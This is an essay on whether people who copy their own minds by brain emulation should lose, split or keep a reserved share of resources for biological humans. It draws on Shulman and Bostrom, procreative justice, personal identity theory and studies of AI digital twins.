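# Should people who copy their own minds lose a reserved share of resources?

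## Reserved shares and the problem of copied minds

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a mind. A scan would record how a person's brain cells connect and behave, and a computer would then run a model detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The running model is called an emulation. If the person survives the scan, the biological original lives on alongside the copy, a digital mind that begins with the original's memories and character but has its own experiences from then on. Because a copy is software, one scan could yield one copy or a million, and copies could make further copies. An original and all the copies descended from that person form a copy family.

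Copying minds raises a question of distribution when resources are shared out per head. Some authors expect digital minds (minds that run on computers, whether or not they are modelled on a human) to outnumber humans one day, and suggest setting aside part of the world's resources for humanity. This reserved share would belong to biological humans, and digital minds could not claim it. People who copy themselves complicate this division, because the original is still a biological human but the digital copies each remember being the person who held the claim. Anyone writing a rule for the reserve must therefore decide whether copying leaves the original's share whole, divides it among the original and the copies, or ends it. Few authors discuss such a rule directly, so it has to be built from published arguments that deal mostly with basic incomes, votes and the treatment of digital minds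 in general.

### The basic-income argument

The worry about numbers comes from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) by Shulman and Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford. They begin with the familiar proposal that, as AI takes over human jobs, the state should tax the proceeds and pay everyone a universal basic income. They then suppose that digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans.

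People can copy software as fast as they can supply hardware to run it, and firms will keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn back its cost. Population growth that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. If producers keep adding minds until the next one earns only what it costs to run, wages could fall towards that cost, which may be too little to keep a human alive. Humans would then come to depend on the basic income just as the number of claimants grows very rapidly.

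The tax base cannot keep up with the number of claimants, so the state has to choose how to ration. An equal payment to every claimant shrinks until it falls below what a human needs to survive. Rationing by benefit also disadvantages humans, because the sum that buys one person a day of life might support a digital mind for a year, so the money goes to the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom see only two solutions, which could be combined: favour humans over digital minds of equal moral status and greater need, or restrict how fast digital minds may reproduce. They compare the first to doctrines of racial supremacy, as a danger to guard against, and note that the second would infringe reproductive liberty if a state applied it to humans. In a later list of tentative principles, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) favour limits on reproduction, which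 they say a universal safety net would need in the short run, whereas a purely human society could leave the matter for the very long run.

This argument assumes that fairness requires the same payment for everyone. David Mathers denies this in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many welfare states pay disability benefits that other citizens cannot claim, and few people call that discrimination. If a human body costs more to sustain than a digital mind, a higher rate for humans may be fair. That seems right, and it considerably weakens the comparison with racial supremacy. But it doesn't limit the number of digital minds. A lower rate for them delays the point at which the budget runs out, and the delay is short if their population doubles quickly.

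Copies of living people add a complication that the general argument can ignore. Shulman and Bostrom say in a footnote that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or another instance of the person copied. A new person would seem to have a fresh claim to a share, but it is hard to see why one person should collect twice. Shulman and Bostrom use voting power as their example when they discuss humans who duplicate themselves, and they don't address income.

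### How much to set aside

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise between humans and digital minds as a whole. They compare three ways of dividing all resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds far better than any human at turning resources into well-being: humans get everything, the super-beneficiaries get everything, or the super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. To someone who simply adds up well-being, the third division is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. To an ordinary human, it may be at least 90% as good as humans getting everything, because an economy run by digital minds would be so much richer than today's. Since each side gives up little, both have reason to agree to it in advance, to avoid a fight and to hedge against being wrong about morality.

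Mathers doubts the second figure. Shulman and Bostrom infer it from the size of the future economy, but he points out that size alone does not show that 0.01% of that economy would be 90% as good for humans as all of it. They presumably assume that more wealth adds little once everybody lives extremely well, but they never say so. Mathers also notes that Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* raised the opposite possibility, that a technically advanced civilisation might invent expensive new ways to improve human lives. He does not think the two works flatly contradict each other, since Bostrom hedges in both.

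How much copying matters depends on whether extra resources eventually stop improving human lives. If 0.01% gives every human more than they could ever use, a few thousand extra claimants do no harm, and a rule about copiers makes little practical difference. But if more resources keep improving human lives without limit, each added claimant takes something of value from everyone else.

*Propositions* offers other figures. Bostrom and Shulman hold that all of humanity should have a significant part of the gains if things go well, and they list three minimum levels, with a case that they think plausible for each but weaker as the list goes on:

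- Everybody gets at least a fantastically good life, including the option of "posthuman" development.
- Everybody gets at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, provided that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them.
- Humanity as it now exists controls a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%, spread broadly.

These levels are far apart. With eight billion people, a quadrillionth each comes to 0.0008% of the total. Dividing the 0.01% of the earlier compromise equally would give each person 12.5 quadrillionths, and dividing 10% would give each 12,500. Bostrom and Shulman do not limit any of the three to people who stay biological, and the first explicitly allows other paths, so a reserve for biological humans alone is stricter than what they describe.

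### How far brain emulation has come

As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a human mind or is close to doing so. The fullest survey, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A chatbot trained on somebody's diary is a simulation in this sense. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up an answer.

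An emulation needs a wiring map, recordings of the living brain and a model that fits both. Researchers have complete wiring maps for a millimetre-long worm and for the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion. The largest piece of it mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or roughly a millionth of the whole. When that map was first released, human proofreaders had checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording lags further behind, since no one has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously.

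Computers can already run neural networks on the scale of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, the low end of estimates for a human brain. Emulating a particular person is harder because it requires a synapse-level map of their brain, and no such map exists for any human. Zanichelli and colleagues class the human-scale runs they review as feasibility tests.

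In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software replica of 139,255 fly neurons steering a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a company blog post, the replica cannot form memories. This is a large gap, because a copy relevant to a reserved share would have to keep learning and remembering as a person does. The title of a blog post by Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to brain emulation, denies that anyone has uploaded a fruit fly. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng observes that scientists have long had the worm's complete wiring diagram and still cannot reproduce its brain activity in a computer.

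Forecasts for simulating a human brain run to decades. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, puts a functional digital twin of the human brain on a twenty-year horizon, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives an estimate of "a few decades". A Stanford project announced in November 2026 also aims to build a digital twin, but its scientists plan to spend five years collecting the data, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about whether the model will work or be useful.

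Those dates may be too early for the case at issue here, in which the original lives on. The mapping methods that Zanichelli and colleagues describe work on dead brains, which technicians fix chemically, remove and cut into slices tens of nanometres thick. Scanners that leave a living person unharmed cannot resolve single neurons, so copying someone who stays alive would require a technique that does not yet exist.

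Digital minds of other kinds could arrive much sooner. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median estimates were a 20% chance of a computer system with subjective experience by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. The respondents thought the first such system would most likely come from machine learning rather than brain simulation. If it did, and arrived by 2040, their median estimate was that digital minds would match the total welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its arrival. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously. If the respondents are roughly right, governments may have to decide on a reserve for humans well before anyone can copy their own mind, and the rule for copiers would be part of a law written for other purposes.

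### Fixed pools and fixed guarantees

The effect of a copy on other people depends on how the reserve distributes resources. If claimants divide a fixed pool, each added claimant makes every other share smaller, whereas if each claimant is guaranteed a set amount, each added claimant raises the total owed.

In a hypothetical case, a reserve pays out 1,000 units a year, 10 to each of 100 people. One of them, Ana, makes nine copies of her mind and remains alive herself. A strictly reserved share would exclude the copies, but they might well demand to count as full claimants, since each remembers drawing 10 units a year.

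The pool now has 109 claimants, and each receives 9.17 units. Ana and her copies together collect 91.7 units, where Ana alone used to collect 10. Each of the other 99 people loses 8.3% of their income through no act of their own. If Ana makes *k* copies, each of the others loses a fraction *k*/(100 + *k*) of their income, which approaches 1 as *k* grows. With 900 copies, there are 1,000 claimants who receive one unit each, so each of the others has lost 90%.

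| Copies Ana makes | Pool: each claimant gets | Pool: Ana's copy family gets | Pool: loss to each other person | Guarantee of 10 units: total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | none | 1,000 |
| 9 | 9.17 | 91.7 | 8.3% | 1,090 |
| 900 | 1 | 901 | 90% | 10,000 |

Ana's own payment also falls, from 10 units to 9.17. Copying makes her better off only if she can draw on what the copies receive, or if she cares about their income as much as her own. If so, her neighbours have the same reason to copy themselves. Once all 100 people have made nine copies each, every family is back to its original 10 units, and each human body has to live on one unit unless its copies share theirs.

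Under a fixed guarantee, Ana's neighbours lose nothing at first. Whoever funds the scheme pays 90 more units a year for her nine copies, and would pay 9,000 more for 900. The copies might cover this by working and paying tax, but not if wages fall towards the cost of running a digital mind, as Shulman and Bostrom think they could. Their basic income starts as a fixed guarantee but becomes a fixed pool when the state can raise no more tax, and the payment then begins to shrink.

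The minimum shares in *Propositions* include both guarantees and pools. A fantastically good life for everybody and a quadrillionth of the universe each are guarantees, while ten percent for humanity is a pool, like the 0.01% in the earlier compromise. If a legislature promised a quadrillionth of the universe to every claimant and drew those shares from the 0.01%, it could supply 100 billion claimants. Eight billion people would reach that limit by making eleven or twelve copies each, if every copy counted as a full claimant.

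## Reasons for and against making copying affect the share

Three rules are possible for someone like Ana. Under a keep rule, the original keeps the whole share. Under a split rule, the original and the copies divide one share among themselves. Under a forfeiture rule, the original loses the share by copying, and the copies get nothing either. The arguments for making copying count against the original come mostly from writing about children, votes and digital minds in general. That work was not written with a reserved share in mind, so applying it to Ana extends it.

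### Losses to people who do not copy

Political philosophers have long argued about who should pay for children, a close parallel to copying. Elford (2023), in *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice*, quotes several who think parents should. Eric Rakowski observes that "babies are not brought by storks" and that particular people are responsible for each child's existence. He argues that once a society has divided its resources justly, two people have no right to make everyone else settle for less by having a child. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams conclude that transfers to a new child should ideally come only from the parents' share.

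Copying fits this reasoning better than childbirth does, because people sometimes have children by accident, while someone who sits for a brain scan and pays for the computer has presumably considered the decision. If Ana's nine copies joined the pool in the 100-person reserve, each of her neighbours would lose 8.3% of their income without having had a say in her copying.

However, the loss comes entirely from giving shares to the copies. If copies get no shares, Ana and everyone else still draw 10 units each, whether she makes nine copies or 900. Taking her share as well would raise her neighbours' income from 10 units to about 10.1 at her expense, without protecting them from any loss. The argument therefore justifies only refusing new shares to copies. If the law did admit copies, the principle that Casal and Williams defend would support a split rule, under which the copies' portions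 would come out of the share of the person who made them, and the original would lose only what the copies received.

A defender of forfeiture might answer that Ana chose to copy herself and must live with the consequences, but the fact that she chose freely does not settle which consequences she should bear. Elford reports an example from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, in which a motorcyclist rides recklessly and injures herself. Perhaps she should pay for her own hospital treatment, or perhaps passers-by may leave her at the roadside to die, or even take her motorcycle. Choosing among these outcomes requires what Olsaretti calls a principle of stakes, an account of which burdens and benefits should attach to a choice. Defenders of forfeiture therefore need a principle that explains why Ana should lose her share for copying herself.

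Elford also separates two grounds for holding people to their choices. One is fairness, since an inequality can be just if the worse-off person brought it about. The other is that people have claims against others who would impose certain burdens on them. The first ground would allow Ana to end up poorer than her neighbours, but it gives nobody a reason to make her poorer. The second would require her to compensate others for any burdens her copies impose on them. Copies that draw nothing from the reserve do not burden it, and if they burden some other public budget, the charge should match that burden.

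### What creators owe to the minds they make

Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI's creators must consider its welfare if it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. They count as creators both the original developer and anyone who causes a particular instance to exist, so Ana is a creator of her copies. They also hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Ana therefore seems to owe her copies something.

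How much a person owes for copying herself depends on what the copies cost. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?*, distinguishes the cost of raising a child from the cost of having another adult member of society. A copy costs almost nothing to raise, because it wakes up with an adult's education and could start work that day. But it needs hardware and electricity for as long as it runs, and as a new member of society it has claims on others immediately.

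Suppose that a copy costs 0.1 units a year to run. Ana can support nine copies for 0.9 units and live on the remaining 9.1, but a hundred copies would use up her entire income. Her duty to support her copies is a reason to limit how many she makes, or to require proof of funds in advance, for instance through a bond. It might also justify deducting the copies' upkeep from her share if they could not earn it themselves. It cannot justify taking away the whole share, because she may have no other money to support them with, just as a state could not enforce a couple's duty to feed their child by stopping their income when the child is born.

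Philosophers also dispute whether creators should pay alone. Tomlin uses the name Parents Pay for the view that they should, and illustrates it with a couple who arrange for a pet to be born and then send their neighbours the vet's bills. On the rival view, Society Pays, everyone benefits from a next generation, so people without children would be free-riding if they left the whole expense to parents. Copies might also benefit others by working and paying tax. This seems a weaker reason to share the cost of copies, since one person could create any number of them, and copies that earn only their own running costs would pay little tax.

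Tomlin's own proposal, Kids Pay, is that adults should contribute towards the cost of raising children because they benefited from being raised themselves. People do not normally owe money for benefits they never requested, but Tomlin argues that a child's situation is special enough to be an exception. This is less of a problem for a copy, because it remembers agreeing to the scan. If it is reasonable for copies to cover their own costs, and they earn enough to do so, the duty to provide for them gives no reason to take any of Ana's share.

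### Access to the digital economy

Another argument appeals to the purpose of the reserve, which is to protect people whom a growing digital population would leave behind. If the reserve compensates people for being shut out of digital growth, it seems odd to keep compensating someone who benefits from that growth through a thousand working copies.

But the fall in wages that the reserve is meant to guard against could also leave copies with nothing to send Ana. Shulman and Bostrom think wages could fall to the cost of running a machine. If they did, a copy that costs 0.1 units to run would earn about 0.1 units, and Ana would receive no income from any of her thousand copies.

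Copying might be very profitable before wages reach that level. The first copies of an admired surgeon could earn far more than they cost, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a set of copies might get most of its income from the intellectual property the copies embody. But one scan can fill any number of posts, so employers may want copies of only a few people. They may also stop paying a premium for a mind once somebody has pirated it. Taking the share from everyone who copies themselves, on the assumption that copying has made them rich, would take it from many people whose copies earn barely enough to pay for their own electricity.

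The copies' wages may also not belong to Ana. Bostrom and Shulman think that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. If Ana's copies are people who work by consent, they earn their wages for themselves, as a grown child does, and parents do not normally lose their pensions because a child is successful. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that closely related AI instances might hold some rights collectively, such as rights in shared intellectual property. On that basis, Ana might claim part of the royalties from something she invented before the scan. Those royalties could count as income, but any reduction in her share would then be due to money she had received, not to the copying itself.

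Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers. Forfeiture could even encourage this, because an original without a share might have to live on whatever its copies handed over, and would gain most from copies who handed over everything.

A test of income would serve the reserve's purpose better than a rule about copying. Someone who owns a data centre profits from digital growth without having a brain scan. If access to that growth weakens a person's claim, it weakens the owner's claim at least as much as Ana's.

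### Copy families as political blocs

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. If claimants governed the reserve by majority vote, it would be easy to take over by copying. If Ana had 900 copies and each could vote, her family would hold 901 of 1,000 votes, enough to rewrite the reserve's rules, including any rule about copying.

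How dangerous this is depends on whether copies vote alike. Bostrom and Shulman note that copying an AI with non-indexical goals produces a population with identical motives. A non-indexical goal, such as ending malaria, doesn't refer to whoever holds it. Many human goals do refer to their holder. For example, Ana wants an income for herself, and each of her 900 copies wants one for itself. When the reserve votes on whether to pay copies, she has reason to vote the opposite way from all of them. On religion or foreign policy, Ana and her copies would probably agree, at least until their different experiences changed their views.

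The problem needs a rule about votes, because stopping Ana's income would leave the 900 copies with as many votes as before. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who made duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. This is a split rule for votes, and it does burden the copier. The rule makes sense because a vote has value only relative to other people's votes. Income is different, since Ana's 10 units buy her food whether or not her copies have an income. If the worry is that copy families would pool their money to buy influence, limits on political spending would address it more directly.

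### Moral status and the two non-discrimination principles

One objection to taking away any of the share is that copying does not change the original person. She still has the same body and the same rent to pay, and her interests matter as much as before.

Shulman and Bostrom state two principles about moral status that help locate the disagreement. Both apply to beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two such beings have the same moral status if they differ only in what their minds run on. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they have the same status if they differ only in how they came into existence. A digital copy differs from its original in both ways, so neither principle alone covers the pair, but an imaginary intermediate case lets us apply them in turn. A flesh-and-blood duplicate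 of Ana, built in a laboratory, would differ from her only in origin, and an emulation built in the same laboratory would differ from the duplicate only in substrate. If both principles hold, all three have equal status.

This helps the copies more than it helps Ana, whose status nobody had reason to doubt. It also makes the reserve harder to justify. Shulman and Bostrom allow that society may treat many digital minds differently because they are so unlike human ones, but they say this defence does not apply to digital minds very similar to ours, such as whole brain emulations. Paying Ana but not her copies therefore cannot be justified by claiming that the copies matter less. It needs another reason, such as the greater cost of keeping a human body alive or the effect of unlimited claimants on everybody else.

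Bostrom and Shulman mention two possible exceptions to the principles. Mary Ann Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, as they do for pets and human babies. Shelly Kagan holds that status can depend partly on what a being might easily have been. Neither exception gives a reason to lower the status of a living human who has made a copy.

Equal status does not guarantee equal treatment, however. A doctor may give the only dose of a drug to the younger of two patients because that patient has more to gain, and parents owe their children things they do not owe strangers. Bostrom and Shulman add that overriding practical reasons may justify legal discrimination between beings of equal status. For example, copies that result from illegal mass replication might be given less political power than similar minds with a different origin, in order to reduce the incentive for making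 such copies and to contain the effects. This is compatible with the ontogeny principle, which concerns how much a being's interests matter, because those interests can matter fully even if the being does not have a full vote.

That limit falls on the copies, who did nothing illegal, and not on the person who made them. It can still deter people from copying themselves to gain votes, because they would gain none. Refusing shares to copies likewise removes the financial motive for making them. Taking the original's share as well would further deter only people who copy themselves for other reasons, perhaps for company or out of curiosity. The example also concerns illegal copying. A state could try people who break a copying law and fine them in proportion to the offence, but that is no precedent for penalising people who copy themselves lawfully.

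### Reproductive liberty and conditional rights

The reproductive liberty that Shulman and Bostrom recognise for humans might protect Ana, though it is unclear whether copying oneself counts as reproducing. In their later work they write that reproductive freedom needs adapting for AIs with superhuman reproductive abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires. A person who can make 900 adults in an afternoon also has such an ability. It is reasonable to think that a freedom developed for people who reproduce through pregnancy should have limits when applied to her.

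The blog post *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that talk of adapting rights greatly understates the problem. Concepts such as consent and exploitation developed among creatures whose drives come from evolution, whereas the designers of an AI choose what it will want. This objection is weaker for copies of living people, because they inherit ordinary human drives. A reply beneath the post describes *Propositions* as the working outline of an abandoned book, which is a reason not to rely heavily on its brief remarks about rights.

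Casal and Williams offer a way to respect the liberty and still protect other people, in which parents decide how many children to have and the resulting transfers come from their own share. A charge in proportion to the cost of each copy would follow this model, but forfeiture would not, since it takes the same amount for one copy as for a thousand. Forfeiture is also a poor deterrent, because once Ana has made her first copy, she loses nothing more from the reserve by making the next 899. A billionaire could ignore the penalty from the start, while somebody who lived on the share could not afford even one copy.

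Another objection is that a share held as a right should not depend on conduct. The strength of this objection depends on why people have the right. If they have it simply because they are biological humans, copying is irrelevant, since a person who copies their mind is still a biological human. If the reserve is a safety net, the share should depend on need, and Ana's need hasn't changed. If the reserve came from a bargain, the parties could have made the share conditional on not copying, as long as people knew about that condition before they were scanned.

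Shulman and Bostrom's defence of human privileges makes them look partly like a right and partly like a bargain. They present the privileges as a practical compromise, which leaves room for conditions. But they also compare them to society's care for minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and British royalty, and few people think the elderly should have to earn their protection by good behaviour. The size of the share also matters. If it is only just enough to keep a person alive, losing it would leave the copier in the position of Olsaretti's motorcyclist at the roadside. Losing part of a share thousands of times larger would be much easier to defend.

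### Does the original survive copying?

This assumes that the woman who leaves the scanning room is Ana. If she is not, the holder of the share no longer exists, and one might conclude that the claim has lapsed, so no penalty is needed. Claims often seem to depend on identity. *Personal Identity*, a survey of the moral psychology of the subject, gives the example of compensation, which seems appropriate only if it goes to the person who bore the burden.

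Parfit's *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* discusses a version of the standard puzzle about a person who divides, in which surgeons split someone's brain and transplant the halves into two bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains why this is a problem for the popular view that a person survives through psychological continuity, the inheritance of memories, beliefs and other mental features. People can survive with half a brain, so if surgeons had transplanted only one half, the recipient would have been the original person. With two recipients, each has an equally good claim to be that person, but they cannot both be, since they are two people and the original was one.

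Parfit concludes that neither of them would be him and that he would have ceased to exist, but that this would be about as good or as bad as ordinary survival. On his view, a person is nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of connected mental events, so once we know how those continue, there is no further fact about survival. He compares the question to asking whether people who revive a defunct club's name and rules have restarted the same club or founded another just like it.

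Ana's case is less symmetrical, because she keeps her whole brain. But many philosophers who hold the psychological view add a "non-branching" condition that a later person is you only if nobody else at that time is also psychologically continuous with you. Olson points out in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that, under this condition, the original person would stop existing even if the scan left the brain unharmed, because there would then be two successors and neither would be the original. The woman who goes home would be a new person with Ana's body and false memories of having lived Ana's life.

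The non-branching view is the only one of these theories that gives forfeiture any support, and that support fails. Even if the woman who goes home has only just come into existence, she is a living biological human and would be entitled to her own share of a reserve for biological humans. If the law followed this view, copying would also end Ana's marriage and cancel her debts, which nobody proposes. Olson imagines Martians secretly scanning his brain, so that he ceases to exist in mid-sentence and no one notices. Under such a law, he would lose his income too.

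But if, as Parfit argues, identity is not what matters, losing it is a poor reason to cancel a claim. The claim might instead depend on psychological continuity, but then the copies would have it as well as the woman at home. Either they would split the share or each would get a full one. Parfit does not discuss claims to resources in the essay, and someone could accept his view of survival while basing such claims on bodily need.

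The natural response to the puzzle is that Ana obviously survives and the copies are new people. Olson agrees that this sounds right, but he thinks believers in uploading cannot easily say it. They hold that a person whose brain was destroyed in the scan could wake up in a computer, so they would have to treat bodily continuity as unnecessary in that case but decisive in Ana's. Olson avoids this problem by arguing that we are material things, most plausibly biological organisms, and that no organism can travel as information. The organism stays behind whether or not the scan harms it. On his account, Ana is the woman who goes home. Her claim therefore stays with her undivided, which favours the keep rule.

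To support this, Olson imagines kidnappers who plan to scan him and then torture either the human with his body or the new person in the computer, and who let him choose which. If copying preserved what matters in survival, a selfish person would be indifferent. Olson is not indifferent, and he suspects that if he were completely selfish he would care only about the human, though he admits he is not very confident about this. If he is right, the idea that Ana benefits whenever her copies prosper is much less convincing.

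Biological survival may still not settle who holds a moral claim. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, reports that Olson and David Shoemaker both consider numerical identity, or being the same individual over time, irrelevant to practical matters such as moral responsibility. Gurba disagrees and holds that any view of our identity has ethical implications. The dispute matters less for the reserve than it would for a prison sentence, because the reserve already uses a biological test for membership, which Ana passes.

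On the theory of branching identity, a person can continue in more than one successor. Carboncopies has published a defence of this view for scans that leave the brain intact, against the common opinion that only the person with the original body carries on. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* bases a version of the theory on the distinction between types and tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed volume is a token. If a person is like the novel, Ana is now one person with ten tokens, and that person would naturally get one share for all ten. One could also argue that every token needs a full income, which would bring back the shrinking pool. But nobody has ceased to exist, so the theory gives no reason to cancel the original claim.

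The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another view, which it traces to David Lewis and others, that a person who is going to divide was two people all along, like two roads that run together before a fork. On this view, ten people were already in Ana's body when the reserve first paid her, and all ten could claim part of the share. This supports splitting the share, but it would be very hard to administer, because the number of people who drew Ana's income last year would depend on how many copies she makes next year.

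A legislature would be unwise to base the rule on any of these theories. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent compares personal identity to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, people might reasonably have counted as the father whichever man took on the role and was accepted in it. Genetics added a further fact, which many societies now treat as legally important. Kent thinks discoveries about consciousness could do something similar for identity, perhaps by suggesting that a person can have only one successor, or that an emulation on an ordinary computer is never the person whose brain it models. A rule that assigned the share to the living human body would not have to change with each discovery, because nobody disputes which member of Ana's family has such a body.

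## What counts as copying and what counts as using an AI assistant

A rule about people who copy themselves needs a test that separates copies from AI assistants, meaning AI systems that act for a person and have no claim of their own to a share. A living body identifies the original but doesn't show whether she has copied herself. People already own chatbots that write in their style and give advice in their name, and nobody proposes to stop their income for it.

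A rule could distinguish a copy from an assistant by where the system came from, how closely it resembles the person, whether it has moral status, whether it could claim a share itself, or whether it acts and earns only for the person. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have written about all five properties, but for other purposes, such as liability and voting, so applying their work to a reserved share means extending it.

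### Person-like AI systems so far

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The people and their simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They also took a personality test and played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to give to a stranger.

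The simulations matched the survey answers of the people they simulated 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Dividing 68.85% by 81.25% gives the 85% "normalised" accuracy the study became known for. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71% on the same measure, so the interview added 14 points. The interview did not significantly improve accuracy in the games.

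Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. Simulations based on interviews alone now reach 69.4% raw accuracy, hardly more than in 2024. The two versions may not score exactly the same questions, but the small gain suggests that a stronger model cannot make up for what a two-hour interview leaves out. In one comparison, simulations that also used survey answers matched their person 73% of the time, while the people matched themselves 80% of the time. Even these simulations predicted choices in the games no better than the sample's average choice did.

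*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker resemblance. Each digital twin was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then answered new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between twins and humans was about 0.20, so people who scored higher than others on an outcome were only slightly more likely to have twins that scored higher than other twins. The newer simulations by Park and colleagues do a little better, matching their own person 3.6 percentage points more often than they match a demographic stereotype.

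People have found uses for such replicas anyway. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes several. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Circle, lets more than 1,000 employees consult an AI agent he trained on his interviews, writing and internal messages. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky has a double that holds about 100 conversations a day, and Greg Buzek, who advises retailers, charges US$30 a month for access to his. A Harvard lecturer offered his double for student meetings, but the students wanted to meet him. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a mother whose clone gives her 15-year-old son advice while she is away. A games media company in Shandong has an avatar of a former employee that answers colleagues' questions, according to People's Daily's *Clones de IA generan debate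 sobre ética en el trabajo* (2026).

### Where the system came from

The personal replicas on sale in 2026 all reproduce what a person has said or written, and none began with a brain scan. A law could therefore count a system as a copy only if it began with a brain scan. This test would include every emulation and exclude all of these replicas. A court could apply it without a theory of consciousness, and the result would not depend on how the system later behaves.

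A scan test would also include things that are not minds. Suppose a hospital scans Ana's brain and runs a model of one small region to plan epilepsy surgery. The model came from her brain, but nobody would call it a second Ana. The test must therefore also require that the system runs a whole mind, with the memories and character the person had when scanned.

Copies made without a scan are harder to deal with. A future developer might reproduce someone's memories and character from decades of recordings. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect this soon, but if it became possible, anyone who wanted to avoid the rule would choose that method. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought brain simulations were the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience in principle. This supports treating a scan as a sign of a mind to protect, but it cannot be the only sign, because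 the same experts expected machine learning to produce the first digital minds.

### Resemblance

Resemblance seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by a copy. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) separates three questions that the word "identity" conflates: whether a system behaves like one particular person, whether it behaves like some human or other, and whether it is an individual with something of its own to lose. A chatbot with an invented personality can pass for human while resembling no particular person, so a resemblance test has to measure likeness to one person to show whose copy a system is.

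Brunet proposes measuring this with a judge who deals with the person and the clone and has to say which is which. If the judge is right a fraction *p* of the time, the judge's advantage over guessing is |2*p* − 1|, and the clone's score is 1 minus that advantage. A judge who is right half the time is only guessing, so the clone scores 1. The clone scores 0.5 if the judge is right 75% of the time and 0 if the judge is always right. It also scores 0 if the judge is always wrong, because someone that reliably wrong must be able to tell the two apart.

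The score depends on the judge and the length of the test as well as on the clone. A stranger who exchanges ten messages with Ana's chatbot may only be guessing, while her husband might recognise it within a minute. A statute would have to specify the judge, the length of the conversation and the score that makes a system a copy. All three choices would be somewhat arbitrary, and developers could aim for a score just below the cutoff.

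A further problem is that an emulation that has run for ten years will have changed, and so will Ana. Brunet argues that the best possible clone diverges from the original as the original would have diverged from itself. It would be strange if Ana's copy stopped counting as hers because it had found religion or lost interest in her old friends. Resemblance is more useful as a reason to investigate. If a system with no known scan behind it could fool Ana's husband for a year, an official should ask how it was made.

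### Moral status

A copy differs from a good imitation because its interests matter. A moral status test addresses this directly and would count a conscious emulation as a copy whatever work it did, but officials would have no agreed way to apply it to hard cases. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) considers systems that might reasonably be thought to deserve as much consideration as a human being, or far less. It argues that we risk a moral catastrophe whether or not we give them full rights, since we may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, or do grievous wrong to persons by refusing.

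If 900 unfeeling systems were admitted to the 100-person reserve, most of the money would go to things that gained nothing from it. But if those systems were conscious copies, treating them as software would let their owner do as she liked with them.

Schwitzgebel treats consciousness as central to personhood. On his assumptions, an AI with no experiences is far short of being a person, and an AI with the full human range of conscious experiences and capacities is one. He also rejects two arguments that someone like Ana might use against her copies. One is that a being cannot be a person if others can duplicate it. The other is that a being has weaker claims on the people who made it, whereas Schwitzgebel thinks its claims on them are stronger.

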